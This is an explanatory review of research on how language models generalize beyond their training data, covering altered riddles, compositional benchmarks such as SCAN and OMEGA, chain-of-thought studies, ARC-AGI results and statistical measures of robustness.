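| | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
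| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| Average of the models | 84.9 | 50.7 | – |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | – |

People did much better on the altered riddles than on the real ones, while every model did worse on them. An average over both kinds of question would have hidden this, because the models got 67.9% of all the questions right and people got 65.8%.

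When models failed on altered riddles, 90.8% of their answers used wordplay or some other unusual reading where the plain one was enough. People made the opposite mistake less consistently, taking the question too literally in 57.6% of their wrong answers to real riddles.

Memory seems to be part of the reason. Models that could complete more of the riddles also solved more of them. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of answering correctly were 43% higher on the original and 24% lower on the altered version. A model that would otherwise be right half the time would therefore be right about 59% of the time on the original and 43% on the altered version.

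The relation is only statistical, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It completed as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but answered 86% of the altered ones correctly, compared with 35% for Opus. A model that has memorized a riddle can evidently still answer an altered version correctly.

The gap averages 34 points and appears in all nine models, so noise is not a plausible explanation. But there are only 30 pairs, and asking each question ten times doesn't add new riddles. The statistical analysis allows some riddles to be easier than others but assumes that removing the trick affects them all equally. The study's very small p-values therefore probably overstate how certain we can be about the size of the gap on other riddles.

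Some of the altered riddles are ambiguous. One original riddle says that December 31 is the end of the year and then asks, "what is the end of Christmas?" The answer is the letter S. The altered version asks "when" instead of "what", and the only accepted answer is December 25. Someone who thinks of Christmas as a season could reasonably say January 5 or 6. The researchers reduced this problem by accepting unexpected answers that made sense. For instance, they accepted the answer that the cowboy's horse has the name of a weekday even when he leaves on a different day. Since people got 80.5% right, most of the altered questions must have been clear enough.

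A better objection is that it may be rational to expect a trick. Most texts that look like riddles are riddles, and "How is that possible?" suggests that something needs explaining. A chatbot might also assume, sometimes correctly, that the user has misquoted a famous riddle. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, whatever we call this behavior, the models responded to the question's form without checking whether it needed a trick. That seems to describe the errors correctly, and the human results show that the wording alone did not force anyone to look for a trick. A chatbot that suspects a misquotation could also point it out and answer the question as written.

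The most important limitation is that the researchers report using no extended reasoning with any of the nine models. They switched it off for Qwen3.5 because the responses took too long. They also asked for a one-sentence explanation, which left the models little room to work through the question in the answer itself. The scores therefore reflect quick answers and may be much lower than the same models would achieve with time to reason.

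The other tests suggest that reasoning would help but might not close the gap. Reasoning models did better on the Alice problem and on questions with irrelevant details, but still made mistakes that depended on small changes. In MemoReason, more reasoning effort left the gap about as large. But most of those reasoning models are older or smaller than the ones that answered the riddles, and developers have since released stronger models. To settle the question, a tester would have to give the same 60 questions to the same models with reasoning on and off, and then to the newer models.

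## Can models combine known skills, handle longer problems and find new methods?

Nobody outside the developers knows how many altered riddles the models had already seen. With a small artificial task, researchers can generate every example from written rules, train a model on some of them and say exactly what is new in the rest.

### SCAN, COGS and CFQ

Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, in which a model turns commands such as "jump twice and walk" into sequences of actions. The neural networks of the time got over 99% right on a random split. But when "jump" appeared in training only by itself, they got about 1% of its combinations right, even though they had seen other verbs combined in every way. On commands that required longer action sequences than any in training, the best network got about 21% right. Kim and Linzen (2020) introduced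 COGS, a dataset of sentences, and found similar results. In COGS, a word such as "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and only as an object in the test set. Models scored 96% to 99% on familiar combinations and 16% to 35% on new ones.

In SCAN and COGS, the researchers chose by hand which combinations to leave out. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, had a program choose them for CFQ, a large set of generated questions with matching database queries. They call the basic parts of a question "atoms" and the combinations "compounds". The program keeps the atoms about equally frequent in training and test, so unfamiliar parts can't explain a failure, while it makes the compounds differ as much as possible. Here is a small example in the style of SCAN:

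| Command | Share of training set | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| jump twice | 50% | 0% |
| walk thrice | 50% | 0% |
| jump thrice | 0% | 50% |
| walk twice | 0% | 50% |

Each of the four words makes up a quarter of the words in both sets, but the two sets have no command in common. To measure this, let p_k and q_k be the shares of item k in training and test:

divergence = 1 − Σ_k p_k^α q_k^(1−α)

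The divergence is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. In the example, it is 0 for the atoms and 1 for the compounds. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The low value for compounds makes their divergence depend mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. If each test command made up 5% of the training set above and each of the other commands made up 45%, and these shares were reversed in the test set, the compound divergence would fall from 1 to 0.15. With α = 0.5, it would be 0.40.

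In this method, called maximum compound divergence, the program searches for the split with the highest compound divergence among those with an atom divergence of at most 0.02. The networks tested scored over 95% on a random split of CFQ but averaged under 20% on these splits.

All these models are very old now. In 2022, an OpenAI model solved at least 99% of every SCAN split when its prompt included examples of how to break commands into smaller ones. SCAN had been online for years by then, so the model's training data may have included the commands.

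### OMEGA's three kinds of new problem

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to mathematics at about the level of AIME. It has 40 problem templates in six areas, and each template has a measure of complexity, such as the number of corners of a polygon. A program fills in the templates and computes the answers. The benchmark's three tests are based on Margaret Boden's classification of creativity.

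| Test | Example from training | Example from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: same method, harder problem | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional: two known skills together | Find the highest common factor of 21385 and 2961. Separately, find the roots of a cubic polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
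| Transformative: a new method | How many distinct five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's? | How many distinct words of length n can be made from n − 1 copies each of c, a and b? |

The compositional problem requires both skills. The polynomials factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1. For the five-letter words, one can add up the cases with one, two and three c's, which gives 130. That becomes unmanageable for words of length n. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ strings and subtract the three that use only one letter, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

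The team first tested four reasoning models from early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini) on increasingly complex problems, with 100 at each level. Accuracy started near the maximum and fell to nearly zero at the hardest level. The problems were short enough to fit within the models' limits. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 often found the right answer early, then checked it at length and sometimes abandoned it. On some hard problems, models seemed to avoid tedious calculations.

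The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 1,000 problems for each test. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that earn a reward. In this case, the model earned a reward for a correct answer.

| Test | Familiar kind of problem | New kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory, logic puzzles | From 30% to 91% | Rose to 83% |
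| Exploratory, geometry | Up 31 points | Up 8 points |
| Compositional | Polygon rotation from 13% to 69%, pattern matching from 6% to 16% | Usually up less than 6 points |
| Transformative | Up 56 points on matrix rank | Often 0% after training |

The gains on harder problems also had a limit. On highest common factor problems, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% whether training covered levels 1 and 2 or levels 1 to 4.

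Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens familiar methods but rarely leads to new ones. The results on transformative problems support this fairly well for this model. Only one category improved notably, by 10 points, and there the model was still using the old method on easy variants where it happened to work. On matrix rank, training lowered the model's accuracy on transformative problems from about 70% to about 40%.

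But a starting score of 70% also means that the supposedly new method was not new to the model. OMEGA controls the fine-tuning data but not Qwen's pretraining data, which earlier tests suggest included many mathematics problems.

The compositional results are weaker evidence. A model that gets only 16% of pattern-matching problems right is unlikely to solve problems that combine pattern matching with another skill, so its failure may have nothing to do with combining skills. The size of the effect is also unclear. The study gives no error bars, and it describes the usual gain as under 6 points, but a follow-up experiment reports gains of 7.5 to 15 points for the original pairs of skills.

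### New maps and longer routes

Researchers can find out whether a model fails at the parts of a problem or at combining them by testing the parts separately on the same problems. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this with shortest-route problems in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew everything in the training data.

Researchers first trained a model on long random walks through several grid maps with some connections blocked, and it learned the maps' layouts. They then trained it to find shortest routes on just one of the maps, which had 2,000 locations. Given a start and an end, the model had to write the route directly as a series of moves (north, south, east or west), without reasoning beforehand. The researchers tested it on maps it knew only from random walks, and on longer routes than it had trained on.

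On the new maps, the model found over 90% of the routes that were no longer than those in training, even though it had never seen a shortest route on those maps. Its success rate fell sharply on longer routes, even on the map it had trained on.

One explanation is that a long route gives the model more chances to make a mistake. To check this, the team split each long route into two halves short enough to fall within the training range, and asked the model for each half separately.

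| | Routes of 21–30 steps | Routes of 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both halves correct when asked separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, when both halves were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The halves got only slightly harder as the routes grew longer, but the model became much worse at producing whole routes whose halves it could solve. If the figure in the last row had stayed at 81.1%, the model would have found about 71% of the longest routes instead of 53%. So most of the decline comes from what Tong and colleagues call "recursive instability", meaning that the model can't reliably apply what it has learned over a longer stretch, rather than from harder halves.

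That may not be the whole explanation. When the researchers asked for each half, they also gave the model the point where the halves meet. A model asked for the whole route has to find that point itself, so it may fail because it can't plan that far ahead, rather than because its moves become unreliable.

The team also varied the training data, the training method and the amount of computation at test time.

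**Data.** With a small training budget, models found 94% of routes on new maps when each training question had one solution, but only 82% when there were fewer questions with 32 solutions each. Coverage, the share of locations on the training map that appeared in the questions, mattered most. More combinations of the same locations couldn't make up for low coverage.

A trial with real mathematics problems gave a similar result. Accuracy on one category rose from 70% to 82% when the training problems covered many sets of operations. It rose to 74% when they covered fewer sets with more problems for each, and to 72% when each problem had ten solutions. But in the easiest category, the first two approaches did equally well.

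Long routes needed different data. For routes of 30 steps, adding a few routes of 32 or 34 steps (about 1% of the training data) raised success to nearly 90%. Adding routes of 22 or 24 steps hardly helped, and adding routes of 80 steps lowered success. After the addition of longer routes, 30 steps is within the range the model trained on, so the improvement is useful for a developer but isn't evidence that the model can go beyond its training.

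**Reinforcement learning.** Models trained by reinforcement learning never did better than the best model trained on worked solutions, on either new maps or long routes. Their advantage was that they didn't get worse with repeated passes through the same data, as models trained on solutions soon did.

**Computation at test time.** Having the model write ten routes and then taking the most common or the shortest one raised scores at every length. Taking the shortest helped more, but with either method, success still fell about as steeply with length as it did without the extra routes.

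The model wasn't allowed to reason before answering, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning would help with long routes. The study also tested a type of question in which the first move depends on the whole route.

### Is chain-of-thought reasoning a mirage?

Chain-of-thought reasoning means writing out intermediate steps before the answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), who are not the Zhao group that lengthened multiple-choice options, argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that it works only on problems close to the training data. They trained models on two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, the operations turn APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN.

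When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training data, the model got 100% right. When it had trained on three of the four possible pairs and the test used the fourth, it got 0.01% right. It also failed on strings one letter longer or shorter than those in training, and on problems with a number of steps that wasn't in the training data. Training on a small amount of the missing kind of problem, about 0.015% of the data, quickly fixed the failures on new pairs.

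After training only on "replace, then move", the model answered every "move, then replace" problem correctly but got every intermediate step wrong. It could do this because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. A tester who checked only the answers would have concluded that the model had generalized perfectly.

Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. Let B be the largest possible error on a question, n the number of training examples, and Δ the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no questions in common. Then, with probability 1 − δ,

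test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

This only sets an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't show that models must fail out of distribution. If the training and test questions never overlap, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which is more than the largest possible error. In the shortest-path study, this is true both for the new maps, where models did very well, and for the longer routes, where they did badly.

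In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that the model had only about 600,000 parameters, far too few for the kind of reasoning that larger models do. He also argues that following a fixed procedure is computation rather than real reasoning, which involves choosing between approaches and changing course. He adds that the study never compares the model with people, who also reason badly outside their own fields.

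The objection about size is much weaker now, because the current version of the study reports similar patterns in models with up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B after fine-tuning on the same artificial tasks. Goedecke is right that the task gives a model no chance to change course. But people also use language models for fixed procedures, and a model that can't combine two operations it knows has a real weakness.

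A more serious problem is that the training data had so little variety. With only two operations and three pairs, a model can learn each pair as a separate task, so training doesn't require it to learn the operations as reusable parts.

In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) used five operations, including reversing a sequence and removing duplicates, and got very different results. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B either on full solutions with intermediate steps or on answers alone. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

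| Training | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step problems, with steps written out | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three-step problems, with steps written out | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three-step problems, answers only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

The model could also use an operation in long chains when that operation had appeared only by itself in training. In this test, accuracy on nine-step problems ranged from 67% to 87%, depending on the operation.

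Accuracy also depends on what the model writes down. At each step, the model normally recorded the current sequence and the remaining operations. When Liang and colleagues removed this record, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

They explain the success by looking at single steps. A nine-step problem is new as a whole, but each step resembles one from training. If R_i is the error on step i, k is the number of tokens written per step and B is again the largest possible error, then

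error on the whole problem ≤ (Bk / log 2) Σ_i R_i

So a model that is very accurate on each step can solve long problems without having seen any in training. If the steps differ from those in training, the upper bound on the error rises.

The table suggests that longer chains do make each step less reliable, as in the shortest-path study, though the effect is much smaller here. If every step had the same chance of success, independently of the others, that chance would have to be 99.8% to produce the score on three-step problems but only 97.5% for nine-step problems. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included many examples of operations like reversing a list, whereas the models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch had no such pretraining.

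*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to handle longer problems, at least in a very simple task where the model must follow a chain of links from a given point to its end. The paper proves that a model of fixed depth can't do this in general if it has to answer at once (assuming a standard conjecture about computational complexity), but that a one-layer model can if it writes out the steps. Rewarding only correct final answers can teach a simplified model to follow the chain link by link, and the method then works on longer chains. But the training data must include enough easy examples, where the starting point is near the end of the chain. Without them, the model learns practically nothing in any reasonable time.

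Whether reinforcement learning helps on hard problems depends on the task, on whether the model writes out its steps, and on the mix of easy and hard examples. The two studies that found little benefit therefore don't show that it can't help.

### Where ARC-AGI stands now

Most of the models in these experiments are small. ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks meant to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, is one way to compare them with the leading models of 2026. In ARC-AGI-1 and 2, a few pairs of colored grids illustrate a rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. All three are now largely solved. The table shows selected scores from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks.

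| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
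| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Progress was fast. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.26%.

The score also depends on what the model can carry over from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's software, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With that software and the highest reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The difference in scores resembles the result of the experiment in which Qwen3-4B lost its record of the current sequence, although the two GPT-6 Astra setups differ in more than one way.

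These games are good evidence that the best models can learn unfamiliar rules, but weaker evidence about how the models learned to do it. The games used for scoring aren't public, but ARC Prize published examples of the format in March, and developers could have trained their later models on similar games. In that case, only the particular games would be new to the models, not the kind of problem. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

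### New proofs and longer tasks

The strongest evidence that models can find new methods comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. In "The Mathocalypse", Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the model can't have copied the proof from its training data. OMEGA's finding that a 7-billion-parameter model rarely changed its method doesn't hold for the best models of 2026.

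We can't tell from the proof which kind of generalization made it possible, though. Finding it may have required combining known techniques, sustaining a very long argument and inventing something new, and there is no matched problem that differs in only one of these. One success is also weak evidence of how often a model would solve similar problems. To estimate that, researchers would need to choose a list of open problems in advance and report the failures too.

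Models can now also complete much longer tasks. The evaluation organization METR measures this with a model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. A METR post on models' ability to do AI research (November 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of tasks, mostly in software.

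This is evidence against the idea that models generally break down on long problems. If a 27-hour task consisted of 27 one-hour parts, and any mistake ruined the whole, a model would need to get each part right about 97.5% of the time to succeed half the time. In practice it can probably succeed that often with lower accuracy on each part, because it can run its code, notice errors and fix them, which the shortest-path models could not do.

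But besides having more steps, a task that takes a person 27 hours may require different knowledge, more planning and other tools than a one-hour task. Nobody outside the developers knows how many similar tasks the models trained on, so the time horizon doesn't measure length generalization in the sense of the shortest-path study, where the researchers knew the longest route in training.

### What small models can tell us about large ones

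Besides being smaller than a frontier model, a model trained on artificial data has seen few kinds of problem, so it may have had no reason to learn a general method. A frontier model may have learned from code, mathematics and ordinary instructions that operations can be combined and repeated, and it can usually reason at length and check its work. The contrast between two operations and five suggests that variety and pretraining can matter a great deal, though the two studies also used different models. Zhao and colleagues found the same failure in models of several sizes, but that doesn't rule out an effect of variety and pretraining if all of the models learned from equally narrow data.

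Small models are still useful for finding what can cause failures. In the shortest-path study, the researchers controlled both the maps and the route lengths, so they could show that coverage helps with new maps but not with longer routes. Such results are hypotheses to test on large models.

One way to test it is to invent operations with random definitions after a model's release and explain them in the prompt. The tester would first check that the model can carry out each operation alone, then ask for chains of 5, 10, 20 and 40 operations, with and without a written record of the current state. The model may have practised following rules a lot, but it can't have seen these chains, and a drop in accuracy as they grow would be much easier to interpret than a failed proof or an unfinished software project.

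## What do the scores measure, and does success under one shift predict success under another?

Two common measures of how much accuracy a model loses on new data can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. One is the generalization gap:

generalization gap = in-distribution accuracy − out-of-distribution accuracy

The other, effective robustness, compares a model with its peers. A researcher tests many models on both datasets and fits a line or curve, f, that predicts the out-of-distribution score from the in-distribution score. Effective robustness is how far a model beats that prediction:

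effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − f(in-distribution accuracy)

Suppose the trend across models is f(x) = 0.5x + 32, with all scores in percent.

| Model | In distribution | Out of distribution | Generalization gap | Predicted by the trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 78 | 12 | 77 | +1 |
| B | 80 | 72 | 8 | 72 | 0 |

B has the smaller gap, but A is one point above the trend line and B is on it. Along this line, a model that scores ten points higher in distribution scores only five points higher out of distribution, so better models normally have larger gaps.

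A bad model can also have a small gap. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions scores about 50% on both datasets, so it has no gap. Someone who wants the most right answers on the new data can ignore both measures and choose A. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method helps with unfamiliar data in particular or just improves the model in general.

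But effective robustness depends on which models the researcher used to fit the trend. A different set of models might give the line 0.6x + 24, which predicts 78 for A and 72 for B. A's advantage would disappear, although neither model had changed.

Both measures also require an in-distribution score, which outsiders can't obtain for most chat models. Testers often use accuracy on the original questions instead, as they did with the altered riddles. The difference in accuracy between originals and variants is worth reporting, but calling it a generalization gap assumes that the originals are closer to the training data than the variants are.

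### How certain is a small difference?

If each dataset has 1,000 questions, the standard error of A's out-of-distribution score is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 1000), or 1.3 percentage points. The standard error of its in-distribution score is 0.9 points, and half of that carries over to the score predicted from the trend. Together, these errors give A's effective robustness a standard error of about 1.4 points, even if the trend is exact. An advantage of one point could therefore easily be due to chance. To reduce the standard error to half a point, the researcher would need nearly 8,000 questions in each dataset.

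With few questions, the usual formula is also unreliable near 100%. If a model gets 98 of 100 questions right, the formula gives a 95% interval from 95.3% to 100.7%, which includes impossible scores. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by using the probability of each possible number of correct answers. It runs from 93.0% to 99.8%, so the true failure rate could be as high as 7%.

When each variant has a matching original, the tester can get a more precise estimate by comparing them in pairs. Let n be the number of pairs, b the number that the model gets right only in the original form, and c the number it gets right only in the altered form. Then

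drop = (b − c) / n

standard error = √[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / √n

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 originals and 80 of their variants right, with 13 questions right only in the original form (b) and 3 right only in the variant form (c). The drop is 10 points with a standard error of 3.9, so the 95% interval runs from 2.4 to 17.6 points. Treating the two sets as unrelated would give a standard error of 5.0 and an interval from 0.2 to 19.8. Pairing narrows the interval because most questions are easy in both forms or hard in both, and those differences in difficulty cancel out. McNemar's test uses the same two counts but shows only whether chance could explain the drop, while the interval also shows how large the drop might be.

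Pairing also works for comparing two models on the same questions, but not for measuring one model's drop between datasets such as SNLI and PAWS, because the questions in one have no partners in the other. In that case, the tester has to account for the uncertainty in both scores, which was the main issue in the dispute over GSM-Symbolic.

### Harder questions or a failure to generalize?

Even a precisely measured drop doesn't show why the model did worse. The new questions may be harder, and the most direct way to check is to give people both the old and the new questions. Suppose a model falls from 92% to 80%. If people fall from 90% to 79%, the new questions are probably harder for everyone, but if people stay at 90%, the problem is specific to the model.

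BERT's average accuracy fell by about 29 points from MNLI to HANS, while crowd workers' fell by 16. Greater difficulty could account for more than half of BERT's drop, but it doesn't explain why BERT's mistakes were concentrated on non-entailed pairs, since people's weren't. Difficulty can't explain the results on the altered riddles, because people did better on them than on the real ones.

Human scores are a limited standard for judging models. People and models find different things hard, and adding ten large numbers without paper is much harder for a person than for a model that can run a program. Human scores also depend on who is tested, and linguists did much better on HANS than crowd workers. Equal drops in percentage points may not be equally serious. A fall in accuracy from 98% to 93% more than triples the number of mistakes, while a fall from 60% to 55% increases it by an eighth.

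A tester can also compare the model with one trained on the new kind of data. Unlike human scores, this comparison can show that the model's architecture is able to learn to answer the questions. For example, BERT reached 100% on HANS after training on similar pairs.

### Accuracy on the line

The classic large study of how well in-distribution scores predict out-of-distribution scores predates chat models and concerns images. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on data like its training data and on shifted data, then plotted one score against the other.

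They first put the scores on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy a into Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stretches both ends of the scale, so the change from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as large as the change from 50% to 51%. On this scale, many of the plots were almost perfectly straight lines. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in out-of-distribution scores that the line accounts for.

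| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a new set collected in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ImageNet-V2, a new set collected in much the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
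| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Earlier theory had given only a limit on the gap:

|accuracy on D − accuracy on D′| ≤ d(D, D′)

If the original and new distributions are far apart, two models with the same in-distribution score could have very different scores on the new data, but for most of these datasets they didn't. In most cases, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating the two scores, not off it. The models still lost accuracy on the new data, so the lines differed from the diagonal, where the two scores are equal.

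The main exception was Camelyon17, in which models detect tumors in tissue images from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy in distribution scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's images. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. The pattern also failed to hold for some kinds of artificial noise, and in the language tasks of BOSS the relation was sometimes curved or negative.

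Miller and colleagues concluded that improving in-distribution accuracy reliably improves out-of-distribution accuracy, at least where the linear relationship between the two holds. They left open whether this is the only way, or the best way, to improve out-of-distribution accuracy.

### When a straight line is a bad sign

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same pattern may mean the benchmarks are flawed. If a shortcut helps in distribution but hurts on the new data, the models that use it most should score higher in distribution and lower on the new data. If models that score higher in distribution always score higher on the new data too, the benchmark may therefore contain no harmful shortcut, in which case it can't show whether a model is robust to one.

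For example, suppose a model can answer each question either by a shortcut, which is right 90% of the time in distribution, or by a proper method, which is right 80% of the time on any data. The last two columns show the results if the shortcut is still usually right on the new data and if it is usually wrong.

| Questions answered by the shortcut | In-distribution accuracy | New data, shortcut right 85% of the time | New data, shortcut right 10% of the time |
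|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 85% | 82.5% | 45% |
| All | 90% | 85% | 10% |

In the third column, accuracy on the new data rises with in-distribution accuracy, and relying on the shortcut appears to help. Only the test in the fourth column measures robustness to the shortcut.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this research, describes a model trained to recognize collapsed lungs. The model learned to detect chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. It would still do well on new X-rays where most diagnosed patients have tubes, but it could fail on undiagnosed patients, who need it most.

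The team examined datasets from the WILDS and DomainBed collections and found that many of the image datasets show accuracy on the line. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, they found that misleading correlations are a concern for language models too. They recommend that researchers testing robustness to shortcuts prefer benchmarks that don't show accuracy on the line and avoid averaging results across datasets.

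The argument is convincing about what a straight line fails to show, but the line doesn't prove that a benchmark has no harmful shortcut. Suppose every model answers half the questions by the shortcut and the other half by a proper method, and the models differ only in c, the proper method's percentage accuracy. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time in distribution and 10% on the new data, the models score 45 + c/2 and 5 + c/2. These scores lie on a straight line, and every model does 40 points worse on the new data. The line is evidence that there is no harmful shortcut only if the models differ in how much they would use one, so a tester should also look at the size of the gap between the two scores.

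A small test set or unstable training can also scatter the points, so the lack of a line doesn't prove that a test is good either. The critics' reasoning fits HANS well. The 100 copies of BERT had nearly identical scores on MNLI but very different ones on part of HANS.

Combining different kinds of examples can also produce a line. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a program to find subsets of widely used out-of-distribution benchmarks where the usual relation breaks down. Such a search will often find a few exceptions by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the examples in these subsets were related in meaning. A model could therefore improve on the test set as a whole while getting worse on one recognizable kind of input.

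### Does success on one test set carry over to another?

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2026) found no stable relation between models' results on different out-of-distribution test sets for natural language inference. If robustness were a general property, a model that did unexpectedly well on one test set would tend to do well on others. The paper used three families of models, OPT, OLMo and SmolLM. The details below come from the preprint, which covers OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 7 to 32 billion. All these models are now old.

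The researchers fine-tuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, then tested it on that dataset and seven others. They removed all the "neutral" pairs, because the datasets label them differently, and asked the models a yes-or-no question about each remaining pair. Guessing would therefore score 50%. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

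| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in distribution) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail (based on science exams) | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS (sentences with rearranged words) | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, so its generalization gap is 10 points on MNLI and 46 on PAWS. The choice of test also changes which model appears to generalize better, with OPT ahead of OLMo 2 by 16 points on SciTail but behind it by 20 on PAWS.

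These scores come from a single point in each training run, and they mix robustness with general quality. To separate the two, Boglioni and colleagues tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning. Let s_t be its in-distribution accuracy at checkpoint t, and s_t^d its accuracy on test set d at the same point. For each test set, they fitted a curve f^d that predicts the second from the first, and computed what was left over:

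e_t^d = s_t^d − f^d(s_t)

This residual is the effective robustness of one checkpoint, measured against other checkpoints of the same model instead of against other models. The partial correlation between two test sets is then the ordinary correlation between their residuals:

ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(e^d₁, e^d₂)

An invented example with four checkpoints shows why this matters.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
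|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Predicted accuracy on either new test | 50 | 54 | 58 | 62 |
| Accuracy on test P | 51 | 53 | 57 | 63 |
| Accuracy on test Q | 49 | 55 | 59 | 61 |

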